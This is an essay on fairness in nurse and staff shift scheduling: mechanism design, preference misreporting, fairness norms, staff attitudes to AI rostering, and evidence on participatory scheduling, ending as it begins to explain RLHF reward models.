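Highsmith's own mechanism is not strategyproof, but it is designed to make lying hardly worthwhile. Caseworkers report how much they value each type of case. The computer gives each of them a budget of artificial money and simulates a market in which they buy chances of receiving future cases. A 40% share in Spanish-speaking teenagers, for example, means a 40% chance of getting each such case that arrives. Popular types become expensive. The computer cuts the budget of anyone whose purchases add up to more than an equal caseload and raises the budget of anyone whose purchases add up to less. Highsmith proves that there are always prices and budgets that make expected caseloads equal and leave no case unclaimed.

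The result is efficient, but caseloads are equal only on average. The median American caseworker gets about 14 cases a quarter, and Highsmith calculates that the expected deviation from an equal share would be at most about four. Four extra cases would be a lot for someone already overworked, but no efficient mechanism can keep caseloads equal after every set of arrivals.

In a large agency with many types of case, a caseworker who reports truthfully already gets almost entirely cases from near the top of their own list, so they have little to gain by lying. Highsmith proves that the chance of gaining more than any fixed amount by lying shrinks towards zero as the numbers of workers and case types grow. The result holds if no type dominates, the number of types grows no faster than the number of workers, and every case counts equally towards the caseload.

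In simulations, Highsmith measured how far truthful workers' caseloads fell short of their best possible balanced caseloads, as a share of the gap between their best and worst balanced caseloads. No worker could gain more than this by lying. The average shortfall dropped from about 21% with four workers to 5% with 60 when the number of case types grew more slowly than the workforce.

With unequal weights, the limit could exceed 50% and did not shrink as the agency grew. If a difficult case counts double, workers can gain by steering towards case types that count for less, and so receive more of the cases they value. This matters for hospitals, which often count a night or weekend shift as more than a weekday one. A ward of 20 to 30 nurses with a handful of shift types is also much smaller and less varied than the setting of the theorem. Highsmith's reassuring result therefore probably doesn't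 apply to most wards, although nobody has tested this.

### Lying when it can't help

Making a rule strategyproof doesn't guarantee honest reports. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match* (2018), Rees-Jones and Skowronek recruited 1,714 medical students who had just gone through the system that assigns new American doctors to hospitals. Truthful ranking is the best strategy for applicants in that system. The students then played a similar matching game for money, and 23% misrepresented their preferences.

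Some people who misreport their preferences may have misunderstood the rules or not trusted them. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2019), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, suggest another reason. People often leave out options they would love but are unlikely to get. Someone who ranks a long shot first begins to hope for it, and failing to get it then feels like a loss. If they mind such losses enough, leaving it out may be sensible. On a ward, a nurse whose requests for Christmas off have failed three years running might stop asking, and the program would then record that she doesn't object to working it.

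People can also misreport their preferences by accident. The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania wanted to replace its course auction with a market that uses artificial money, in which a computer buys each student the best schedule they can afford. In *Can "Complex" Market Designs Make it from Theory to Practice?*, Budish (2015) acknowledges that it is reasonable to wonder whether such a complicated mechanism could work in practice. Students must report how much they value different courses, and there are far too many possible schedules for anyone to rank them all.

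Budish and Kessler tested this with Wharton students in *Can market participants report their preferences accurately (enough)?* (2022). The students reported how much they valued real courses, and the researchers used these reports to build schedules under both the old and the new system. The students then chose between pairs of schedules without being told which system had produced them. They tended to prefer the new system's schedules, and the experiment helped persuade Wharton to adopt the new system. But their choices sometimes contradicted their reports, and these mistakes noticeably reduced the benefits. Students had more trouble reporting how strongly they preferred one course to another than which one they preferred.

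This is awkward for staff scheduling, because the sum, the min-max rule and Nash welfare all depend on how strongly people feel. If Chloe reports 10 for Sunday, the ward can't tell whether she is lying or has misjudged how much she minds. Asking only for rankings would avoid some of these errors, but it would also hide whether someone mildly prefers a day off or needs it for a family wedding.

### Do staff really game their shift requests?

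There seems to be very little direct evidence on how often staff misreport their preferences. None of the scheduling studies discussed so far compared what staff requested with what they privately wanted, as Budish and Cantillon did for students. Claims about how often nurses exaggerate are therefore mostly guesses, and what follows is inferred from course allocation.

Harvard's students manipulated the draft when they knew which courses were popular, cared about the result and could see how an early pick would help. Staff usually meet the first two conditions. Everyone on a ward knows that Saturdays and Christmas are in demand, and people who face the same system every month have many chances to learn what works. The third is less certain. A ranked list processed in rounds is easy to understand, but few nurses could work out how entering a higher number would change the result of a weighted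 sum with hundreds of constraints. They might still learn that colleagues who mark everything as urgent do better.

Staff also have reasons for honesty that students lack. Amira and Joan work together, and Joan may find out that the family event Amira claimed Saturday for never took place. In the anesthesiology department that Gross studied, physicians mostly avoided competing requests, so they had little to gain by lying. But when people hold back a request to avoid a clash, their reports also differ from what they want.

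A hospital could test for misreporting by copying the Harvard design. It would ask staff in a confidential survey which days off they most wanted next month, make clear that the answers would not affect the roster, and compare those answers with the requests staff submitted a few weeks later. If staff requested Saturdays more often and quiet weekdays less often than they had in the survey, as Harvard students did with popular and unpopular courses, the hospital would have good reason to suspect that its rule was encouraging people to misreport.

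## What do staff themselves consider fair?

The formulas for fairness leave a ward with several defensible rosters, and staff will accept or reject these based on their own ideas of fairness. Researchers usually distinguish three norms for dividing a burden. Under equality, everyone carries the same share. Under need, people carry less if the burden would hurt them more. Under equity, people who have contributed more get more in return. This last name is confusing because many people, including some scheduling researchers, use "equity" to mean equal shares or fairness in general.

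Amira and Joan both want the same Saturday off, and need seems to favour Amira, who has a family wedding. But Joan has worked the last three Saturdays, which could support her claim under any of the norms. She may have had fewer free Saturdays than her colleagues, her effort deserves some return, and she is tired and needs the rest. So even if the whole ward agrees on a norm, someone still has to decide what those three Saturdays count as.

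Staff also care about how the ward reaches its decision and how they hear about it. Researchers distinguish four kinds of justice at work:

- Distributive justice concerns the outcome, such as who gets the Saturday.
- Procedural justice concerns the way of deciding, such as whether the same rules apply to everyone and whether Joan can put her case.
- Informational justice concerns whether anyone gives Joan an honest and adequate explanation.
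- Interpersonal justice concerns whether the person who tells her treats her with respect.

The formulas for comparing rosters measure only distributive justice. In *Work Allocation Justice in Saudi Nursing* (2026), 17 nurses in Riyadh described fair work allocation as a matter of transparent procedures and respectful treatment as well as outcomes. They linked unfairness to short staffing, the lack of written policies and differences between leaders, and a better formula would not fix these problems. For *Algorithmic Fairness in Shift Scheduling*, Bieri and Matt (2025) interviewed 19 healthcare workers at three Swiss hospitals because developers of scheduling software still lacked an account of what workers consider fair.

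### Equality in general, need in particular

The most direct test of the three norms is *Fairness and Decision-Making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* by Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020). They interviewed three healthcare workers in depth, then asked 51 others to rate the fairness of decisions in imagined scheduling conflicts on a 7-point scale. Most people named equality when asked what makes a schedule fair in general, but need came first in the concrete conflicts.

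| Decision in the conflict | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Based on need | 5.06 |
| Based on equality | 4.57 |
| Based on past effort | 4.11 |
| Made jointly | 4.84 |
| Made by the scheduling system | 4.33 |

Even past effort scored slightly above the middle of the scale, so on average people didn't find any of the norms plainly unfair. But if staff see long service as a kind of past effort, these ratings give little support to choosing shifts by seniority, as airline pilots do.

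The difference between joint decisions and the system's decisions is about as large as the difference between need and equality, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper reports F(1,49) = 3.31, which gives a p-value of about 0.075. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05 and doesn't match the p-value the paper states. The study therefore doesn't establish that staff mind when software decides.

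The answers about equality and need conflict less than they seem to. Equal shares are a sensible standard for a whole year, before anyone knows whose wedding will fall on which weekend. When particular requests clash, people know the reasons behind them, and ignoring those reasons would seem callous. If weddings, exams and funerals come to everyone about equally often, a ward can settle each clash by need and still end up with roughly equal shares.

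The raters also had nothing to lose, because the colleagues in the scenarios were imaginary. This makes it easy to call it fair that a colleague with a wedding gets the day off. A nurse who has to work that Saturday instead might put more weight on equality, but we can't tell from hypothetical scenarios whether she would.

### Whose needs count?

When some people's needs recur every week, deciding by need gives the same colleagues extra work for years. Suppose a ward has 20 nurses and needs 10 of them every Saturday, so an equal share is 26 Saturdays a year. If six nurses with young children never work Saturdays, the other 14 have to work about 37 each. Even if each decision favored the person with the stronger reason, the overall split is hard to defend to someone without children.

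Staff without children can feel that their wishes come last. In the Australian focus groups described in *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design*, many participants thought that colleagues with young children got preferential treatment. One nurse had worked every Saturday and Sunday for two months and felt "pushed to the end of the queue", despite having family and friends to see. Parents in the study felt badly treated too. One midwife's childcare centre opened too late for her to reach early shifts, and another had months in which the ward granted none of her requests. The researchers didn't check these perceptions against the rosters. Both groups could be right if the ward was short of staff.

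Deciding by need also requires people to reveal their reasons. Amira can mention a wedding to anyone, but a nurse with a custody hearing or a fertility appointment might rather work than explain, so the rule favours people whose reasons are easy to talk about. Telling only the manager would give her more privacy, but colleagues whose requests were refused wouldn't know what outweighed them. Keeping reasons private also makes it harder to combine need with joint decisions, which Uhde and colleagues' participants rated fairly highly, because a group can't compare reasons it hasn't heard.

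Claims of need are also open to abuse. A ward can check its records to see how many Saturdays Joan has worked, but it can hardly ask for proof of every family event. Staff who exaggerate gain an advantage over those who don't, as they do when they inflate a penalty score. A ward could limit this by letting each person claim an urgent need only a few times a year. That would work for weddings but do little for a parent who needs the same help every week.

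Another danger is that managers respond to whoever complains most. The Australian researchers asked 688 nurses and midwives about redeployment (moving staff to another area, often just before a shift). One wrote that the same people always had to move "because we do not complain". On a scale from 0 (totally unfair) to 100 (totally fair), staff rated redeployment 34.6 on average, while 14 unit managers rated it 72.5 on average. All 14 managers also believed that staff usually got the shifts they asked for, but only about 60% of staff said the ward usually or always supported their requests.

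The managers were judging their own work, which probably explains part of the gap. They also see things that staff don't, such as how many requests clashed and why the ward was short. That is a reason for them to publish more about how they decide, because without a written rule even a scrupulously fair manager can't prove that they were fair. Fewer than a third of staff said their ward had roster guidelines, and focus group participants suspected roster managers of saving the best shifts for friends.

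### Would staff rather have software decide?

Nurses in Switzerland had mixed feelings about scheduling software, which seems to offer a remedy for favouritism. In *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling*, Gerlach, Renggli and colleagues (2025) held four online focus groups with permanent nurses, temporary nurses and people who draw up rosters. The paper gives the number of participants as both 21 and 22. None had used AI to schedule shifts, so they were describing hopes and fears.

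Many participants found their current scheduling opaque, even where the formal rules were the same for everyone. One hospital had tried self-scheduling, but the unpopular shifts often still went to the same people. Participants hoped AI would be neutral and spread shifts more fairly. A hospital nurse thought it would help if decisions no longer felt personal, because this would take pressure off whoever made them. Those in charge of rosters mainly wanted to save time.

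Participants' main fear was that a program would miss how people were coping. "A computer can't feel how someone's really doing," said a home care nurse. Participants wanted human planners to stay responsible and have the final say.

*Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems* (Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the same discussions. Fairness and participation mattered to 18 of the 21 people, 13 saw potential in AI, and 8 had concerns about its reliability or the loss of human oversight. Given how the discussions went, some people probably had both hopes and concerns, although the last two figures add up to 21, which suggests no overlap. The participants were also a few volunteers talking in groups, where people influence one another, so the figures are weak evidence about nurses in general.

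The two wishes also conflict. A program is neutral because it ignores who is friends with whom, but a manager who can overrule it for a nurse close to exhaustion can also overrule it for a friend. A ward could reduce this risk by recording every change and the reason for it, though some reasons would again be private. Gerlach and colleagues also point out that even when a program applies its criteria perfectly, people can still disagree about whether the criteria are fair. For example, letting one person work only Mondays and Tuesdays may seem fair to one team and unfair to another. The researchers recommend that staff help define fairness for their own workplace.

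### The same refusal from a person and a program

In *What to expect from opening up 'black boxes'?*, Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021) tested how people react to the same decision from different deciders. They asked 209 healthcare professionals to imagine that either a human or an automated system had refused their request for leave. Participants received no explanation, one based on equality, or one based on equity.

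Participants felt that the human treated them with more respect and gave them more of a voice, but they saw the automated system as more consistent. Leaving out the explanation lowered their ratings of informational justice only when a human had decided. Perhaps people expect reasons from a colleague but not from a machine. Software may still need to explain itself, since people may resent getting no explanation even if they didn't expect one. The experiment included no explanation based on need, the norm that came out best in Uhde and colleagues' scenarios.

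In the second part, participants took the role of the decision-maker and could hand the decision to an automated system. Those who handed over an unpleasant decision often held someone or something else responsible for it, and they responded differently when the person affected asked for a reason. Software may well take pressure off managers, as the Swiss nurse hoped, but partly by giving them something to blame. If Joan asks why she has to work and her manager replies that the computer decided, she can no longer turn to the one person who could have reconsidered.

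Studies of other management decisions seem to disagree about whether people prefer software. *Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence* (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a field experiment on performance evaluation in which employees considered AI fairer and more accurate than the average human manager. HKUST's *AI managers may be efficient do workers trust them* (2025) reports that workers trusted AI managers much less than human ones, even when both made the same decisions. One of the studies behind this finding asked 400 employees in the United States to imagine delivering food for a platform under either an AI system or a human regional manager.

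These results are compatible because trust differs from perceived fairness and the studies made different comparisons. Qin and colleagues compared AI with managers who may have judged performance worse, whereas the delivery workers compared identical decisions. People may prefer a human to a program that decides equally well, but prefer the program if the human decides badly. A ward with a trusted manager could therefore lose goodwill by switching to software, while one where staff suspect favouritism could gain it. However, neither study was about rosters, and evaluating performance from data leaves less room for personal circumstances than deciding who gets a Saturday off.

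Software may also change which kind of fairness matters most to staff. *Fairness In Healthcare E-Rostering* (Bieri, Matt and colleagues, 2026) compares software with human scheduling, using data from 185 healthcare workers. How fair the scheduling seemed to workers depended on how predictable the schedule was, how much control they had over it and how well they got on with their supervisors. The fairness of outcomes mattered more for job satisfaction, relative to the fairness of the procedure, when software did the scheduling than when a person did, perhaps because people take a program's consistency for granted and look at what they got. If so, a hospital can't expect staff to accept bad rosters just because the software applies the same rules to everyone.

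### A hospital that made the switch

In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) followed 156 nurses at a 671-bed teaching hospital in Taiwan through six months of manual scheduling and six months with an AI system. The nurses' average rating for fairness rose from 2.9 to 4.2 out of 5, and for transparency from 2.6 to 4.3. In interviews, 18 of 24 nurses described fairness as built into the system and no longer dependent on a manager's goodwill.

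The hospital had no comparison group, and several things changed at once. The share of shift preferences met rose from 72% to 88%, so nurses may have found the new system fairer because it gave them more of what they wanted. They also received training and explanations. About half looked at the explanations regularly, and those who looked more often were more satisfied, but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look.

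Shia and colleagues also report that the system stopped novices from getting too many undesirable shifts. Novices made up 27% of the nurses, and their share of night shifts fell from 42% to 27%. The underlying counts are hard to believe. The published table gives novices exactly 69 shifts in each of four categories before the change and 49 in each afterwards. It also lists only 164 night shifts in the first six months, although eight departments with one nurse each on duty at night would have needed 1,448. These oddities don't directly affect the survey ratings, but they are a reason to be cautious about the whole study.

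Staff had little say in what the system counted as fair. Four nurse managers and two information specialists chose the weights, giving 30% to equal workloads and 25% to preferences. The oversight committee of 13 included one elected nurse representative. The ratings rose anyway, which suggests that people can find a system fair without helping to design it, at least when it grants most of their wishes.

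Equality still conflicted with individual wishes. When the researchers reran the system with a 40% weight on equal workloads, the share of preferences it met fell from about 85% to 79%. Of the 24 nurses they interviewed, 11 raised the problem of the system overriding strong personal preferences to keep shares equal. An explanation made this easier to accept, but some nurses were still unhappy.

The explanations also didn't cover why one nurse had to work instead of another, which a disappointed nurse might want to know. The system predicts how much work each nurse can take on, using 18 factors such as fatigue, experience and recent overtime, and shows the nurse how much each factor contributed. To protect privacy, nurses see only their own data. Joan could learn that her low overtime had made her a good candidate for Saturday, but not why she had to work instead of Amira, because that would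 require information about Amira.

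## Does a say in the schedule make staff more satisfied?

Giving staff a say in the schedule might get them more of the shifts they want, make them feel more in control, or improve their health and keep them in the job. It can do one of these without the others. Joan could get every Saturday shift she asks for because nobody else wants them, and still feel she has no influence. Amira could feel fully in control of her schedule, but exhaust herself by working four long days in a row to get a long weekend.

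Most of the large studies come from Finnish public hospitals, where many wards have switched to participatory scheduling. On a traditional ward, the head nurse drafts a three-week roster and staff can ask for particular shifts. On a participatory ward, staff enter the shifts they want into shared software, which shows how many people each shift still needs and who else will be working. Each ward sets its own rules, such as a minimum number of night shifts per person. Staff and the head nurse then adjust the plan, and the head nurse approves it.

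Four studies compare these two methods:

- Turunen, Karhula and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of using participatory working time scheduling software on sickness absence*, compared 121 wards that adopted the software with 117 that didn't. The wards had about 9,000 employees in all.
- Karhula, Turunen and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of using participatory working time scheduling software*, compared 283 employees on participatory wards with 394 on traditional ones, using payroll records and surveys from 2015 and 2017.
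- Shiri and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Using Participatory Working Time Scheduling Software on Employee Well-Being*, compared the survey answers of 881 users and 1,144 non-users over two years.
- Turunen, Karhula and colleagues (2022), in *The Time-Varying Effect of Participatory Shift Scheduling on Working Hour Characteristics*, followed 16,488 employees from 2015 to 2019, of whom 6,143 started using the software.

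The same research institute led all four studies, which draw on overlapping hospital records, so they are not independent tests. Staff in these studies were not asked how satisfied they were with their rosters. Evidence on satisfaction comes from smaller and weaker studies.

### Do staff get the shifts they want?

The Finnish studies can't answer this most basic question because they have no record of how many wishes each method granted. In the 2022 study, participatory scheduling made no difference to how often staff worked their shifts as planned, but that doesn't show whether the planned shifts were the ones they wanted.

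The Taiwanese hospital that switched to AI scheduling met more preferences afterwards, but a program drew up the roster, so the result doesn't show what happens when staff draw it up together.

Staff may also take leave when their requests are refused. In the Australian survey reported in *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design*, about 55% of nurses and midwives had taken personal leave because of an unmet roster request. If a nurse takes leave on a Saturday she was refused, the roster still shows a refusal, but she has the day off and a colleague has to cover for her. A hospital that wants to know whether a new method grants more requests should therefore look at absences as well as the roster.

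### Do they feel more in control?

The evidence that participatory scheduling increases staff's reported control over their shifts is fairly strong. In the study by Karhula and colleagues, staff on participatory wards had about 3.2 times the odds of reporting high instead of intermediate control, after adjustment for their earlier answers and other differences. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 1.7 to 6.1. Shiri and colleagues found that staff who used participatory scheduling were about a third as likely as non-users to report low control (risk ratio 0.34, interval 0.25 to 0.46).

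The groups differed before the change, though. In 2015, 50% of the staff on the future participatory wards reported good control, compared with 29% on the others. Karhula and colleagues suggest that the wards that volunteered may already have had more flexible habits. Shiri and colleagues tried to correct for such differences. They estimated each person's chance of being a user from 43 characteristics, then gave more weight to people whose characteristics were more typical of the other group. This made the groups more alike, but they still differed noticeably on five characteristics, including control over shifts. The effect is large enough that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

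### Are they more satisfied?

Tucker, Epstein and Dahlgren (2026), in *Promoting Sustainable Work Hours Through Participatory Scheduling*, surveyed 248 nurses and care staff at two Swedish hospitals and matched the answers of 238 of them to 90 days of working-time records. All the respondents already used participatory scheduling, so the study compares better and worse versions of it. Only 29% of those invited took part, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

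The researchers grouped the survey questions into six features of the scheduling process. The most important was support and personal influence, which includes whether the manager is open to discussing someone's hours. Staff who scored one unit higher on it, roughly one standard deviation, had about twice the odds of being satisfied or neutral about their working hours (odds ratio 1.92, interval 1.30 to 2.82). They were also less likely to think often about leaving, but not significantly more likely to enjoy their jobs. How easy the software was to use didn't predict satisfaction.

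The study can't show whether being heard matters more than getting one's way, because its score for support and influence includes the statement "My schedule wishes are met to a large extent". A nurse who gets the schedule she wants scores higher even if nobody listens to her. The survey also measured everything at about the same time, so it can't rule out that satisfied staff judge their managers more kindly.

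A French survey points the same way but is harder to interpret because its figures conflict. Pajoux and Loizeau (2026), in *The effect of schedule management empowerment on hospital attractivity and nurses' loyalty*, questioned 208 hospital nurses, about a third of whom helped to make their schedules. Of those who helped, 65% were satisfied with how their schedules were made and managed, compared with 39% of the others. Nurses who helped were also more likely to see a good effect on their work-life balance (49% compared with 22%). Elsewhere, the paper puts satisfaction at 81% among those who helped and 40% among all the nurses. If 65% and 39% were right, the overall figure would be about 47%. The difference may be real, but its size is uncertain.

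The interviews that followed suggest what nurses dislike about having no say. One nurse had been moved to orthopaedics without being consulted and resigned after a month. Others wanted to know their shifts further ahead or be able to swap them with colleagues.

Staff can also like their roster without being more satisfied with their job. The review *The Impact of 12‐Hour Versus 8‐Hour Shifts on Intensive Care Unit Nurses* describes one unit where the share of nurses satisfied with their roster rose from 30% to 99% after a switch from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts. In another study in the review, nurses on 12-hour shifts liked their roster too, but were no more satisfied with their job in general than nurses on 8-hour shifts.

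### Does their health improve?

A say in the schedule mostly doesn't make staff more satisfied, as far as the surveys show. Karhula and colleagues made 12 comparisons of sleep, sleepiness, health and work-life conflict. The only significant change was that fewer staff were often very sleepy in connection with evening shifts (odds ratio 0.40, interval 0.16 to 0.99). With 12 comparisons, one result this close to the threshold could easily be due to chance.

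Shiri and colleagues studied a larger sample and found that users were less likely to sleep six hours or less (risk ratio 0.70, interval 0.52 to 0.95) and less likely to rate their ability to work as poor (0.74, interval 0.55 to 0.99). They found no significant effect on psychological distress, general health or work-life conflict. The result for work-life conflict is surprising, because fitting work around family life is one of the main reasons for giving staff a say.

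In *Implementation of self-rostering (the PRIO-project)*, the Danish researchers Garde, Albertsen and colleagues (2012) studied 28 workplaces, half of which introduced self-scheduling. Some let staff set the start and length of their shifts to within 15 minutes, while others let them choose among predefined shifts. According to the summary by Turunen and colleagues, both approaches increased staff's control over their hours, but health and recovery improved more in a group whose control had increased less. This result does not fit well with the theory that control itself makes people healthier.

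One version may have made staff less satisfied with their working hours and more likely to consider changing jobs, according to the systematic review *Effectiveness of Workplace Interventions for Improving Working Conditions*. The review rates the Danish research as having a high risk of bias, partly because the workplaces weren't assigned at random. Albertsen (2023), in *Self-rostering*, stresses that results differed greatly between workplaces and that each one's reason for making the change mattered. A scheme meant to give employees more influence may work differently from one meant to help the employer fill shifts.

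### Two opposite findings on absence

Both studies by Turunen and colleagues use difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change among those who didn't adopt the software from the change among those who did. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the software.

In the 2020 study, employees on traditional wards averaged 0.66 spells of sickness absence per quarter in 2015 and 0.70 in 2017. On participatory wards, the average was 0.64 in both years. The simple difference of 0.04 spells therefore comes from a rise on traditional wards, not a fall where staff gained a say. After adjusting for when each ward started and other factors, Turunen and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.048 fewer spells per employee per quarter (interval 0.018 to 0.077), which they report as a fall of about 6%.

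Days lost to absences of one to three days fell by 7%, or 0.06 days per employee per quarter (interval 0.02 to 0.10), which is about one day every four years. The researchers estimate the savings at roughly €37 per employee a year and call this conservative, but they used the largest of their three estimates and didn't subtract the cost of the software.

In the 2022 study, short absences instead rose by an average of 0.2 days a year among people who used the software (interval 0.1 to 0.4), or about 6%. The increase grew over time to 0.8 days in the third year (interval 0.5 to 1.0), or 22%. The number of absence spells of any length also rose in the third year, by 0.5 (interval 0.4 to 0.7). Only the 1,847 people who started in 2017 had used the software for that long, and early starters may not be typical. The paper's abstract describes the effects on absence as negligible, which is fair for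 the average increase but not for the 22% rise in the third year.

Both results could be correct, because the 2020 study measured ward averages and the 2022 study followed people who stayed in shift work for all five years. Suppose a ward has 20 nurses who each take four days of short-term sick leave a year. Five of them leave, and their replacements take one day each. The 15 who stay now take four and a half days each. The ward's average falls to about 3.6 days, although everyone who stayed is absent more. Turunen and colleagues mention staff turnover as one of several possible reasons for the conflicting results, but they didn't test it.

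The 2022 study is more relevant to a nurse who already works on a ward because it follows individuals. It gives no reason to expect that a say in the schedule will reduce sick leave, and some reason to worry about the long run.

### Choosing tiring schedules

The hours staff chose may be part of the problem. Karhula and colleagues found that shifts of 12 hours or more rose from 6.8% to 8.3% of all shifts on participatory wards, but only from 4.7% to 4.8% on traditional ones. Long weeks and weekend work increased in both groups, and the difference between the groups disappeared after adjustment.

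The larger 2022 study found a wider range of changes. By the third year, participatory scheduling had the following effects:

| Feature of the schedule | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Weekend work | +4.0 (3.1 to 4.9) |
| Less than 28 hours to recover after the last night shift | +1.0 (0.1 to 1.9) |
| Weeks of more than 48 hours | +0.8 (0.3 to 1.3) |
| Shifts of more than 12 hours | +0.8 (0.1 to 1.5) |
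| Single days off | +0.8 (0.1 to 1.2) |
| Less than 11 hours between shifts | no significant change |

Most of these changes are small, and Turunen and colleagues don't show that the changes caused the extra absence. Their model, as they describe it, already adjusts for long weeks, long shifts and weekend work. If so, something else must explain at least part of the rise.

Long weeks can give staff longer stretches of time off, which is an understandable reason to choose them. The employees in Karhula and colleagues' study had contracts for 114 hours and 45 minutes every three weeks. A nurse who works 48 hours in each of the first two weeks has less than 19 hours left to work in the third, so that week is close to a holiday. In Sweden, too, staff who liked to bunch their shifts together to get longer leave were more likely to work many weeks of over 40 hours.

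A parent who lives far from the hospital may be right to prefer three long days to five short ones, even if the long days are somewhat tiring. But people may find it easier to picture the extra days off than the fatigue, and patients and colleagues bear some of the risk when a tired nurse makes an error. *Guidelines for Reducing the Adverse Effects of Shift Work on Nursing Staff*, a review, describes a case study in which the people drawing up rosters had little preparation for the task and often neglected fatigue in favour of lifestyle.

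One remedy is to warn people how tiring a planned schedule is, which the Finnish software can do by colouring it from green to red. About 2,000 employees changed their shifts after checking this rating. Turunen and colleagues conclude that the tool weakened the harmful effects. Short absences did rise less among these employees, by 0.5 days in the third year instead of 0.8. But weeks of more than 48 hours rose by 0.9 points, slightly more than among all users. Use was also voluntary, so the tool may have attracted people already careful about their health.

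The Swedish evidence on warnings is confusing. Tucker and colleagues tested whether their six features of the scheduling process predicted nine signs of an unhealthy schedule, such as many night shifts or short rests. Only three of these 54 links held up after a correction for the number of comparisons. One was between warnings and long shifts. The researchers write that staff who received warnings worked fewer long shifts, but their table of averages shows *higher* warning scores among staff who worked long shifts. The pattern in the table would also make sense, since a planned 12-hour day is more likely to trigger a warning.

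Another remedy is a hard constraint, such as the Finnish law that since 2020 has guaranteed staff on irregular shifts 11 hours of uninterrupted rest in the 24 hours after a shift begins. University of Jyväskylä's *The harmful aspects of shift work can be prevented through shift planning* (2025), a summary of Turunen's doctoral research, reports that absence fell by 13% in units that had to change their schedules, compared with units that didn't. That is nearly twice the 7% fall in short absences attributed to participatory scheduling in the 2020 study. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different years and use different measures of absence, but it suggests that a ward shouldn't give up its rest rules to grant more wishes.

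### Do fewer people leave?

There is little evidence that self-scheduling helps managers keep staff, though they often hope it will. *Retaining Healthcare Workers* (De Vries, Lavreysen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 55 studies of ways to reduce turnover, only two of them on self-scheduling. One covered 1,497 nurses in four American hospitals. Turnover rose by about 1.5 percentage points in two of the hospitals and fell by more than 5 in the other two, but the study didn't isolate the effect of self-scheduling from anything else that changed.

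The other study compared self-scheduling with fixed schedules in cancer care. It ran no statistical test on turnover, but it found that managers more often asked self-scheduling staff to change shifts at short notice. Such requests may especially annoy a nurse who has carefully arranged her own month.

The Swedish and French surveys measured intentions instead. In the French survey, 41% of nurses said schedule management would affect whether they stayed, and 40% said it wouldn't. Many people who think about leaving never do, so these answers can't replace records of who left.

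### What else could explain the benefits?

Wards that adopt participatory scheduling may differ from those that don't. Difference-in-differences removes any difference that stays constant, such as one ward always having had a better manager, but not the effect of another change that happens at the same time. If a new head nurse introduces the software and also treats people better, the software's estimated effect will include the effect of the better treatment. The Danish project has a similar weakness, because the researchers recruited workplaces that were already planning to introduce self-scheduling (Albertsen, Garde and colleagues, 2014, *Work-life balance among shift workers*).

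Staff got better software as well as a say in the schedule. It showed them staffing needs, their colleagues' shifts and a rating of their own schedule. Some of the benefit may come from this information, most of which a manager could share while still writing the roster herself.

Attention from managers may also make staff more satisfied. Participatory scheduling requires training and meetings about the ward's rules, and people may feel better simply because someone has asked for their views. If this were only a novelty effect, it should fade, but the fall in absence on the Finnish wards grew over the first year and a half. That counts against novelty as the explanation, though the wards that started early may also have been the keenest.

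Finally, staff may value knowing their shifts in advance more than choosing them. Every nurse in the French survey whose schedule was confirmed three to six months ahead was satisfied, while 75% of those who got only 15 days' notice were dissatisfied. *Job Satisfaction, Quality of Life, and Turnover Intention Among Nurses* found that nurses on pattern-based shifts had higher job satisfaction and quality of life than those on traditional rotating shifts, but did not differ in their intention to leave. If people want predictability most, the old cyclic schedule may suit them better than its inflexibility suggests.

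Some staff can also lose out even when the average improves. Tucker and colleagues warn that self-scheduling may lead to competition for the best shifts, which puts less assertive staff at a disadvantage. Karhula and colleagues cite Hansen, Nabe-Nielsen and colleagues, in *Self-rostering and psychosocial work factors*, for the finding that some employees felt strong injustice about how their workplace used the new method. The general effect of self-scheduling on perceived fairness is unclear. Tucker and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wynendaele and colleagues as linking it to a weaker sense of justice, while Shiri and colleagues cite the same study as linking it to a stronger one.

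A randomized trial could answer much of this question, and Shiri and colleagues call for one. None of the studies of self-scheduling described here assigned wards at random. Such a trial should be feasible, since *Shift Schedule With Fewer Short Daily Rest Periods and Sickness Absence* reports one that randomized groups of health care workers to a different shift schedule. A useful trial would have three groups: wards that keep their old method, wards where the manager writes the roster with new software, and wards where staff use the same software to write it together. Comparing the last two groups would show what having a say adds beyond the effect of the software. The trial should run for at least three years, because the Finnish rise in absence was small until then.

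### Penalty scores and how people feel

Researchers who compared the sum, the min-max rule and other fairness measures in scheduling algorithms judged the results by penalty scores or indices calculated from them. They didn't ask the people who would work the rosters. For example, Constantino and colleagues slightly lowered the worst-off nurse's penalty, but it is not known whether that nurse would have noticed the difference.

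A lower penalty may not make someone more satisfied. The penalty covers only the wishes they entered, not how far ahead they learned their shifts or whether anyone listened to them. It can also fall while their health gets worse. If Amira asks for four long shifts in a row and the program grants them, her penalty is zero, no matter how tired she is by the fourth.

Researchers could test the link with fairly little extra work by using the method Budish and Kessler used with Wharton students. A ward would collect requests as usual, then build one roster that minimizes the total penalty and another that follows the min-max rule. Each nurse would see her own shifts under both, without knowing which rule produced which, and say which she preferred and by how much. A few weeks after working one of the rosters, she would rate it again. If the nurses' ratings didn't match the penalties, the ward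 would know that the penalties its program minimizes are a poor measure of satisfaction.

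## What does a language model learn from people who disagree?

A scheduling program works from requests that nurses enter under their own names. The developers of a language model usually start with only a pool of anonymous judgments, each showing which of two answers someone preferred.

In the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from these marks to give every answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). Developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, which says that the chance of a person preferring *y* to *z* is

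1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))

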